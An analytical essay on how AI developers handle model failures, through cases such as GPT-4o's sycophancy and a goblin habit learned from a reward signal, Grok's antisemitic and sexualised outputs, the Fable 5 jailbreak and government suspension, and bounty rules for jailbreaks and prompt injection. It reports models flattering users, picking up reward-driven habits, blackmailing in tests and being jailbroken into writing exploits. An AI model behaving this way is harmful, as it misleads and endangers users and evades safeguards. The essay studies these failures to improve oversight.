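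This still did not explain why the creatures turned up for users who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI found that as mentions rose with the Nerdy prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, which suggests the model had carried the habit over from one setting to the other.

OpenAI also describes how the habit could reinforce itself. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. If rewarded outputs mention goblins, the examples do too, and the model becomes still more likely to mention them. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins. Further searching also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

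OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. Removing the signal also prevents it from reinforcing any other habits it might favour, whereas the filter only catches words that someone thought to list.

Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they began testing it in Codex, so the company added an instruction to its developer prompt, which suppressed the habit without removing it from the model. Users who want the creatures back can remove the instruction with a command the company published.

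### When each kind of fix was still possible

The table shows what OpenAI could still do at each stage of the two cases. OpenAI has not published the date GPT-5.5 started training.

| Date | Situation | Fixes still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April 2025 | Some testers find the GPT-4o update slightly off | Hold the launch, change the reward signals and train again |
| 27 April 2025 | Everyone on ChatGPT has the flattering model | Edit the prompt in hours, or roll back in about a day |
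| May to August 2025 | OpenAI is preparing GPT-5 | Change the reward signals for GPT-5 |
| November 2025 | Goblin mentions are up 175% in GPT-5.1 | Patch GPT-5.1, and look for the cause in time for later models |
| March 2026 | OpenAI has linked the goblins to Nerdy, and GPT-5.4 is in use | Retire Nerdy at once, and change the reward signal for later models |
| By late April 2026 | Staff are testing a trained GPT-5.5 | Edit the prompt, or delay the model for more training |

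Removing a reward signal after training doesn't change the model's weights, so the model keeps what it learned from that signal. To undo this, the developer must train the model further or go back to an earlier copy and repeat part of the training. It must then repeat its tests, because new training can introduce new faults.

OpenAI could therefore still have made a deeper fix to GPT-5.5, but only by delaying the release. If a fix misses the training run and the developer won't move the release date, only a patch is possible. Few people would delay a major model because it talks about goblins. The same constraint applies to a dangerous failure, though the case for a delay is then much stronger.

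A simple calculation shows how the release schedule affects the number of patches. Suppose a developer starts training a new model every P months, releases each one L months after its training starts, and never changes a run once it has started. When researchers find the cause of a fault, the next run starts after P/2 months on average, and the repaired model comes out L months later. Meanwhile, the developer releases an average of L/P models that were already in training and still have the fault.

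If, for example, a developer starts a new model every two months (P = 2) and releases each one three months after starting it (L = 3), then on average the fix reaches users after 4 months and 1.5 faulty models come out first. If the developer starts a model every month instead, the fix arrives after 3.5 months, but three faulty models come out first. The faster schedule brings the deeper fix forward by half a month but doubles the number of launches that need a patch. The same engineers may have to write those patches and look for causes, which is how Repenning and Sterman's capability trap begins.

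Finding the cause takes additional time. In this example, about four months passed between OpenAI's first count of goblins and the end of the Nerdy personality, and two more models started training with the fault in that time. An investigation in November might have failed, because the clue came from a larger rise in GPT-5.4. But if it had found the cause before GPT-5.5 began training, that model would probably not have needed the extra instruction.

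Developers have more flexibility in practice than in the model. Post-training comes late in an AI model's development, so a developer that finds the cause of a failure after pretraining has begun may still be able to change the reward signals.

### How long testers had before launches

Longer testing before a launch makes staff more likely to find a fault while there is still time to retrain. Press reports since 2024 describe OpenAI shortening its testing, but they mix statements the company stands behind with claims from unnamed employees.

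OpenAI has confirmed the most about the original GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024. In a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal, a representative of the team in charge of the company's new tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, said anonymously that the team had completed them in one week. He considered that sufficient but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

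Three other unnamed people were harsher, saying that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One said, "We basically failed at the process." Employees had nevertheless expected the model to pass. They objected to how the company made its decision, and none claimed that it had released a model it knew to be dangerous.

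Jan Leike, who had co-led a team on long-term risks at OpenAI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer who had left the company in February, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

OpenAI had prepared for the tight schedule. Its team rehearsed the tests in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests turned up anything alarming, the company planned to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that it had already tested. This would have protected users without moving the date, but it would have left no time before the launch to find out why the newer version had failed.

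A year later, the Financial Times reported a much larger cut in testing time, again from unnamed sources. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the claim that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, a reasoning model, because OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relays the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

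OpenAI replied that it had automated much of its testing. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation weakens the comparison, since a computer can run tests in a day that might take people weeks. But OpenAI's automated tests missed the flattery of April 2025, and its human testers only half noticed it. Cutting test time would do more harm where the company depends on people to spot something odd.

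The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI tested checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model still in training. OpenAI said these were almost identical to the finished models. How much it matters that the tests used checkpoints depends on the training that follows. The changes behind GPT-4o's flattery were all made in post-training, and each had looked harmless before OpenAI combined them.

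Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that on or shortly before 16 April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would stop assessing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It said it would deal with those risks by other means. The flattering update came out nine days after their article. The abandoned assessments concerned dangers such as propaganda and election interference, so there is no reason to assume that they would have caught the flattery.

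The evidence about GPT-5.2, from December 2025, is more contradictory. Altman had declared a "code red" over competition from Google. TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert* repeats a claim from The Verge's unnamed sources that OpenAI had moved the release up from later in the month to 9 December. Another news report, *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, says some employees had reportedly asked for a delay so they could improve the model.

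OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, only a month after its previous ChatGPT update, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Executives denied that the model was a response to Google and said they had worked on it for many months. Fortune (2025) quotes one as saying that the code red helped the release but was not the reason for its timing. Executives also said that early customers, including the note-taking company Notion, had been testing the model for several weeks, so it must have existed before the code red.

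These statements could describe a model that took months to develop and came out somewhat earlier than planned. They do not establish whether safety staff lost any time. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports a tradeoff unrelated to safety. Altman admitted in January 2026 that the company had put coding and reasoning ahead of writing, and he promised that later versions would write better.

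In 2026, developers began releasing some powerful models in stages. In April, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to selected partners instead of the public. Altman told OpenAI staff that GPT-5.6 would also go to a small group first, at the federal government's request, according to two people who spoke to The Information. In August, OpenAI said it was delaying its Astra model because hackers might use it to overwhelm cyber defenders, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. OpenAI began a limited release of Astra in September.

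Release dates are therefore less rigid than they might seem from the reports of 2024 and 2025, at least when a developer fears a serious attack. A staged release also gives the developer some time to respond before most people have the model. But the developer may use that time to strengthen filters and access controls, since neither requires another training run. These announcements also omit how many days safety testers had with each model.

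### Releasing a model to find its faults

Developers can reply that they discover some failures only when many people use a model. In its account of the flattery, OpenAI argued that no set of tests could predict every issue and that real-world use helped it spot subtle ones. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, made the same case in 2023: "You have to get it out and test it with people." *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as an example of an approach it considers less cautious than full laboratory testing.

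The goblin example supports the developers' case. No automated test had revealed the habit, and OpenAI found the link to Nerdy by comparing real users' chats. The company then traced the habit to a reward signal and built new tools for auditing its models, which could help with more serious faults. In the GPT-4o case, too, it named probable causes within a week of the rollback and changed the training of the next major model. OpenAI still looked for the cause in both cases, and the fast patches gave it time to do so.

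OpenAI's testers had noticed before the full release that something might be wrong with GPT-4o. A test for sycophancy was also feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. But only the public's complaints were strong enough to outweigh the model's good metrics.

Finding faults this way also means that users bear the harm, as in Arora and colleagues' model of firms that sell first and fix later. The harm from a verbal tic is trivial. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people were hospitalized and three died. They do not attribute these cases to the April update, which was in general use for only a few days, but the cases show how badly users can be harmed while a developer is learning from them.

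A developer can get some of the benefit of delaying a release, with fewer drawbacks, by releasing the model to a small group first. OpenAI did this with the flattering update, but the A/B test missed the problem because it measured whether people liked the model and came back to it, and flattery improved both. Running the same test for longer would have kept producing good results, whereas scoring those conversations for sycophancy might have exposed the problem while OpenAI could still retrain the model.

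## What do public outcry and government orders reward?

Public complaints got OpenAI to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update within days, which the company's own testers could not do. Complaints have this effect partly because anyone can check them. When a user posts a screenshot, other people can type the same question and know within minutes whether the company's repair works. Checking whether the company has removed the cause is much harder, because outsiders would need access to the training data and reward signals, or a long search for variants of the failure. Critics and officials who want proof soon therefore tend to settle for proof that the reported behaviour has stopped.

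### What a retest can show

Public pressure over a reported failure favours patches, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fault takes 50 forms, each occurs in 20% of attempts to trigger it, and the public has seen only one. A patch that cuts the reported form to zero and leaves the other 49 alone still leaves an average failure rate of 19.6%. Fixing the underlying cause cuts all 50 forms to 1%, which is far better overall but slightly worse than the patch on the one form the public has seen.

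If 100 people each retest the reported form once, the chance that at least one of them sees the failure again is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, after the cause-level fix and zero after the patch. The cause-level fix is therefore more likely to produce an embarrassing new screenshot, even though it made the model almost 20 times safer.

The result depends on people retesting only what they have read about. A journalist who made ten attempts at the unreported forms would have an 89% chance of finding a failure in the patched model and about a 10% chance of finding one in the model with the deeper fix. A developer can also make both repairs, but once the patch has ended the complaints, the deeper fix has to compete for staff without that pressure. Disaster preparedness similarly competes for money with relief, which voters reward.

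### Google Photos and Grok

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. In January 2018 Tom Simonite of WIRED tested the app on about 40,000 images and got no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", although it found many other animals. Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of The New York Times tested the app in 2023, and it still could not find a gorilla. Google told them that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm.

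Former employees told Grant and Hill that Google had trained the system on too few photographs of Black people. Google may well have corrected that in the intervening eight years, but users can't tell because the block hides the result. Even with a much better model, Google would have reason to keep the block. The app sorts billions of photographs, so a very low error rate could still lead to another screenshot of a mislabeled photograph, and few people complain that they can't search for gorillas.

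The block held for years, but repairs to Grok by xAI (now SpaceXAI) have been less durable. On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks in public posts on X. The company deleted posts and removed a line from the system prompt that had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Four days later it apologised and blamed an update to code outside the model. It said the update had given Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it had removed the code.

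This explanation came quickly, but it was incomplete because it did not address why a model told to be blunt and match a user's tone would praise Hitler. Answering that might have required studying the training data. In November 2025 Grok said in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been designed for disinfection, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. The July repair evidently did not prevent this failure, but the failure may have had a different cause, so it doesn't prove that the repair was shallow.

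At the start of 2026, X users were asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing, and Grok was posting the results publicly. On 9 January X limited the feature to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation. On 14 January X said it had stopped the Grok account, including for paying users, from editing images of real people into revealing clothing.

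Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, sometimes telling it that the person had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and for 29 of 43 in late January, even though Grok's public account was posting far fewer of them. The company had acted first where the failure was public. A failure in a private chat produces no public post, so it adds little to the pressure unless somebody looks for it.

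### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a leading AI model over a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June the company released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

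Public criticism led Anthropic to change its safeguards within two days. Some of them had been invisible, so users couldn't tell when they took effect. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take time to make robust because outsiders can probe them, and that invisible ones had let it "ship quickly". It called this the wrong tradeoff and promised to notify users whenever a safeguard switched them to an older model.

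The more serious dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. On Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary to express concern.

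Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. A letter imposing export controls arrived early that evening.

Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

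The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say by how much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the model too restrictive at its first release.

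Anthropic also tested whether the bypass had exposed anything unusual, and found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed only routine defensive work, which its filters block as a precaution.

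### The government's case and the outside assessments

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the administration's side, as given on X by David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Sacks wrote that the jailbreak had defeated the guardrails separating the public model from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He argued that a bypass giving access to a cyberweapon was clearly serious, particularly since Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as one.

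Officials were also worried about Chinese access to Mythos. They told Axios that they had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that an organisation abroad with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. A source close to Anthropic said that the case involved a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had revoked the access without needing the threat. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

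The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that this was "not a real issue". The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. Both accounts could be accurate if Anthropic offered to discuss the report but would not take the model down.

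Independent specialists mostly supported Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the report contained. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls. They wrote that such models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but not uniquely so, and that other models could reproduce the reported results.

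This evidence has limits. Anthropic gave Moussouris the report, and she also signed the letter. Many signatories use these models for their own work, so the restriction would hurt them. They could judge the reported results, but not any classified intelligence about who might want to use the model. The evidence from the government's own AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is secondhand. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

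Other critics objected to how the decision was made. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight, but calls this decision arbitrary because there was no formal testing process or agreed threshold for danger. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised questions about the administration's motives. Sacks denied that the decision was connected to the company's earlier disputes with the government.

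### What the order rewarded

On 12 June Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. After more than two weeks of investigation it still thought so, but by then it had trained a classifier to block the behaviour. The government's demand for a fix explains the classifier better than Anthropic's assessment of the severity, which had barely changed. Sacks had said publicly that the administration wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, and officials told the company in private that the controls would end once it addressed their concerns, according to Fortune (2026).

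The patch may have added little security. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, some users can get much the same help from the older model. But the classifier does give officials a result they can verify, because they can try the reported technique on Fable 5 and see that it fails.

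Anthropic could do even less under the first deadline, which gave it 90 minutes. Retraining and evaluating a classifier would have taken at least that long, so the company could only withdraw the models or refuse.

Anthropic's planned share sale made the demand hard to resist. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of $965 billion while the government could switch off its best models at will. Extra refusals for programmers were a small problem by comparison. Another developer facing a similar report would have good reason to widen its filter before arguing about severity.

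But the government wanted more than a patch. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the commitments in Lutnick's letter lifting the controls. Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments, which cover its future conduct well beyond one jailbreak. A source familiar with the administration's thinking had told Axios that an "attitude fix" might be enough. Nobody outside the talks can say how much the classifier mattered compared with the cooperation.

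It is also unclear how the developer could have fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its filters are supposed to allow some security work and block the rest, so there will always be requests near the boundary. The government could reasonably have asked how many variants of the technique still worked. The 99% figure covers only the specific technique in Amazon's report, not its variants.

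Anthropic later moved the boundary back. It has since drafted a severity scale on which a jailbreak counts as informational if it adds nothing to an attacker's existing tools. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August change to a different set of filters. In the company's tests, the change cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic changed the cyber filters in September, with Fable 5.1. They now block 60% fewer harmless requests, partly because, according to Anthropic, customers may use the model to discover vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. About two months after the settlement, the company allowed much of the kind of work that had alarmed the government in June.

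### What incident-reporting laws require

A government order issued in an afternoon leaves no time to diagnose the failure. Legislators can write rules in advance, so they could require developers to explain a failure as well as stop it, but the main American laws on reporting AI incidents don't require an explanation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

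California's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York's requirements are very similar. A developer can comply with either law without knowing why the incident happened.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which obliges them to report serious incidents. Its safety chapter requires signatories to report the chain of events, the harm, their response and a root cause analysis. They must also describe related patterns from their monitoring, such as near misses, which could reveal variants of the failure.

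| Rule | First report due | Root cause required? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |

The European deadlines are not generally longer, but companies must also file follow-up reports. A signatory has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A short first deadline therefore need not prevent diagnosis, provided that a later deadline is set for the explanation.

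Even so, a European root cause analysis could be shallow. The code defines it as a description of the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the user's inputs and any safeguards that failed. A developer could arguably satisfy this by naming the prompt and the filter that missed it, without examining why the model answered. The code also requires the developer to report its response to the incident, but a fast patch would count as one.

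The American laws can also be defended on the grounds that they are meant to warn the authorities of an emergency, and requiring a full explanation could delay the warning. The laws also cover few of the failures that cause public outcry. California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it would probably not have applied to Grok's posts or the Fable 5 jailbreak. The European code covers serious harm to fundamental rights, which might include some sexualised images of real people. So for most failures, the only outsiders who demand an explanation are journalists and the public.

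### Why a company may not want the cause in writing

Explaining a failure can carry a legal risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a record of a model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". To prove negligence, an injured person must generally show that the company failed to take reasonable care. That is easier to show if the company's own engineers have written a memo describing the fault and estimating how often it will recur.

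American rules of evidence may give companies another reason to favor patching. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company had been negligent. The rule is meant to keep companies from being afraid to make repairs. Many federal courts, however, have declined to extend it to a company's investigation of what went wrong. The rule thus protects a patch shipped after an accident but may not protect the written diagnosis, though the company's lawyers may be able to keep that confidential on other grounds.

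Barton-Cooper and Gleave offer two pieces of evidence that the fear affects AI developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge that the lack of any other reply could equally be due to a small or disorganised safety team. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but withdrew its support after a public backlash. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that it avoided keeping records.

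A court can also find a company negligent for a danger it should have known about, and an ignored email with screenshots would look bad to a jury. A company that investigated a fault and responded sensibly has evidence of reasonable care. Developers do publish some diagnoses. OpenAI explained the goblins, and Anthropic published its study of why its models resorted to blackmail. But the first fault was harmless and the second appeared in fictional tests, so neither account gave an injured user much evidence for a lawsuit. The fear of liability would probably matter most where someone had been harmed, which is also where the public most needs an explanation.

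### Pressure that pays for more than patches

Outcry can also lead companies to explain their failures and add staff. Without public complaints, OpenAI would have had little reason to publish its diagnosis of ChatGPT's flattery, and xAI would have had little reason to explain Grok's antisemitic posts.

After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic promised a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock, dedicated teams for joint research with the government, and computing power for government testing. The monitoring team will mainly help it patch faster, while the joint research could address deeper problems, depending on what the government wants to study. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had also doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams, which left fewer people for other work.

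Pressure also affects which dangers get attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that Anthropic opened a public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 order, while its programme for chemical and biological weapons remained open only to people it had accepted. They attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. The timing supports their explanation, though weapons information may also be harder to handle safely in an open programme.

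The most promising result of the dispute is that Anthropic agreed to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. A separate executive order, signed earlier in June, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers can offer their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Thirty days is ample time to retrain a classifier and may be enough for some fine-tuning. It is unlikely to be enough to find an unknown cause and retrain a large model, so that kind of fix would probably also require the government to let the release date slip.

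## What do bug bounties and red-team contracts pay for?

Developers also pay outsiders to attack their models. A bug bounty pays only for results, while a red-team contract typically pays for time. The largest bounties for jailbreaks go to testers who get a model to answer a whole list of forbidden questions. None of the main programmes offers a comparable sum for finding out why the model answered them.

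### What each programme buys

OpenAI's biology bounties began in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on its own. The company wanted a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers (OpenAI, *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025).

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) describes a second round that summer, which offered $25,000 to the first tester to clear all ten questions with one prompt without setting off the moderation system. The first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000, and OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success. Testers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering every prompt, answer and finding.

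In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the biology bounty permanent and raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. It still chooses the testers and requires an NDA. The programme now has no closing date to cut a study short, but its scope changes with each new model. GPT-5.5 went out of scope on 27 July, so anyone still studying why that model failed had to start again on GPT-5.6 to earn a reward.

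Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and extracts detailed answers to a set of biology questions. An earlier round, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), paid up to $25,000 and ran until 18 May 2025. It let testers attack classifiers that Anthropic had not yet released, so the company could still redesign them without disrupting customers.

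After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic opened a public channel for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that it requires no NDA but pays nothing.

Google excluded jailbreaks when it first set criteria for AI bugs in 2023, and again when it launched a dedicated AI bug bounty programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as saying that such a programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". The programme instead pays for security flaws, such as an attack that changes data in a victim's account.

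Google had given fuller reasons a year earlier in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who wrote it, and a model may have infinitely many. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a bug. Engineers can often settle this for ordinary software by checking whether both reports lead to the same faulty code, but for jailbreaks they would need to find out whether the two work for the same reason, which is cause-level research.

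| Programme | Top payment | What earns it | May testers publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI biology, GPT-5 round (2025) | $25,000 | First single prompt to clear ten questions | No, under the NDA |
| OpenAI biology (since July 2026) | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak | No, under the NDA |
| Anthropic biology | $35,000 | A new universal jailbreak with detailed answers | Only with Anthropic's consent |
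| Anthropic cyber channel | Nothing | No payment for any report | Yes, once both sides agree the timing |
| Google AI programme | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Security flaws, not jailbreaks | Yes, after reasonable notice |

### What an explanation would earn

In a hypothetical example, a tester plans to spend 40 hours attacking a model and has a 10% chance of winning $25,000. Her expected prize is $2,500, or $62.50 an hour. If she spends another 80 hours working out why the defences fail, for no extra pay, her expected earnings drop to about $21 an hour. If only the first success wins, the delay could also let a rival win before her. If that halved her chances, her expected earnings would fall to about $10 an hour.

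She could look for the cause only after she wins. She would then do the extra work in one case out of ten, and her average would fall only to about $52 an hour. But she could instead spend those 80 hours on two more attempts at similar prizes, together worth $5,000 on average. A developer could therefore buy an explanation for about a fifth of the prize, if the tester cares only about money and can find other prizes with the same odds.

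The actual odds may be much worse. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype of the company's filters, and none found a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers took part in a public challenge in February 2025 and four teams won a total of $55,000, an average of about $160 per participant. At those rates, many testers are probably working out of curiosity or for their reputations. Such people might study the causes of failures without pay, but an NDA removes much of the reputation they could gain.

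Some programmes pay more for a better report. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* describes bonuses for quality and novelty that can raise Google's top AI reward from $20,000 to $30,000. A tester who diagnoses a fault could earn these bonuses, but Google first needs to reproduce the fault. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and Google's staff have struggled to reproduce faults even from well-written reports. Reliable instructions for triggering a fault are therefore valuable to them with or without a diagnosis.

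OpenAI added a quality bonus to its bounty for security flaws in November 2026. A tester can now earn up to $172,000 for one finding, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) puts the reward for an exceptional finding at $100,000 before bonuses for quality, loyalty and time-limited campaigns. Even this base reward is twice what OpenAI pays for a universal jailbreak in biology.

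OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, which comes closer to paying for a remedy. OpenAI (2026) launched it in March for faults such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a user's AI agent will read. Jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may pay for harmful flaws outside its listed categories if they have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that testers can earn up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems if their reports include clear recommendations.

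This rule pays testers to think about repairs, but a discrete step is more likely to be a patch than a change to the model's training. An outsider could recommend that an agent ask for confirmation before sending an email, but they would need to know which reward signals OpenAI had used before they could recommend a new one. The same lack of access would limit what any developer could get from a bonus for explanations. Outside testers can often work out which features of a prompt get past a filter, but they usually can't trace the weakness to its source in training.

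OpenAI also requires reported prompt injections to work at least 50% of the time. This saves its staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes less reliable attacks that could still succeed often across many users. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed about 10,000 times if tried once on each of a million users.

A grant can suit research into causes better than a prize, because the researcher gets paid even if the first idea fails. In 2024 Google planned to give grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and other faults outside its programme. It hoped to learn how to judge their impact and recognise duplicates, which would have dealt with two of its objections to paying for jailbreaks. The programme it launched the following year still excluded jailbreaks.

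Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws, which excludes jailbreaks, gives the company some reason to look for causes. Anthropic pays a single bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying issue, so it saves money when it recognises a shared cause. In May 2026 it was working on a broad fix for ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding tool, and warned testers that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. This avoids paying repeatedly for variants of a fault that engineers are already fixing. But testers who expect no payment have less reason to look for new variants, which would help the engineers check whether the fix is broad enough.

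### How rules can reward breadth

A list of ten questions encourages testers to look for a broad weakness, because a trick that works on only one question earns little or nothing. A technique that gets an answer to each question 80% of the time, independently, has only about an 11% chance of getting answers to all ten in one pass. But testers can try again, and smaller awards for partial success make an imperfect technique worth reporting.

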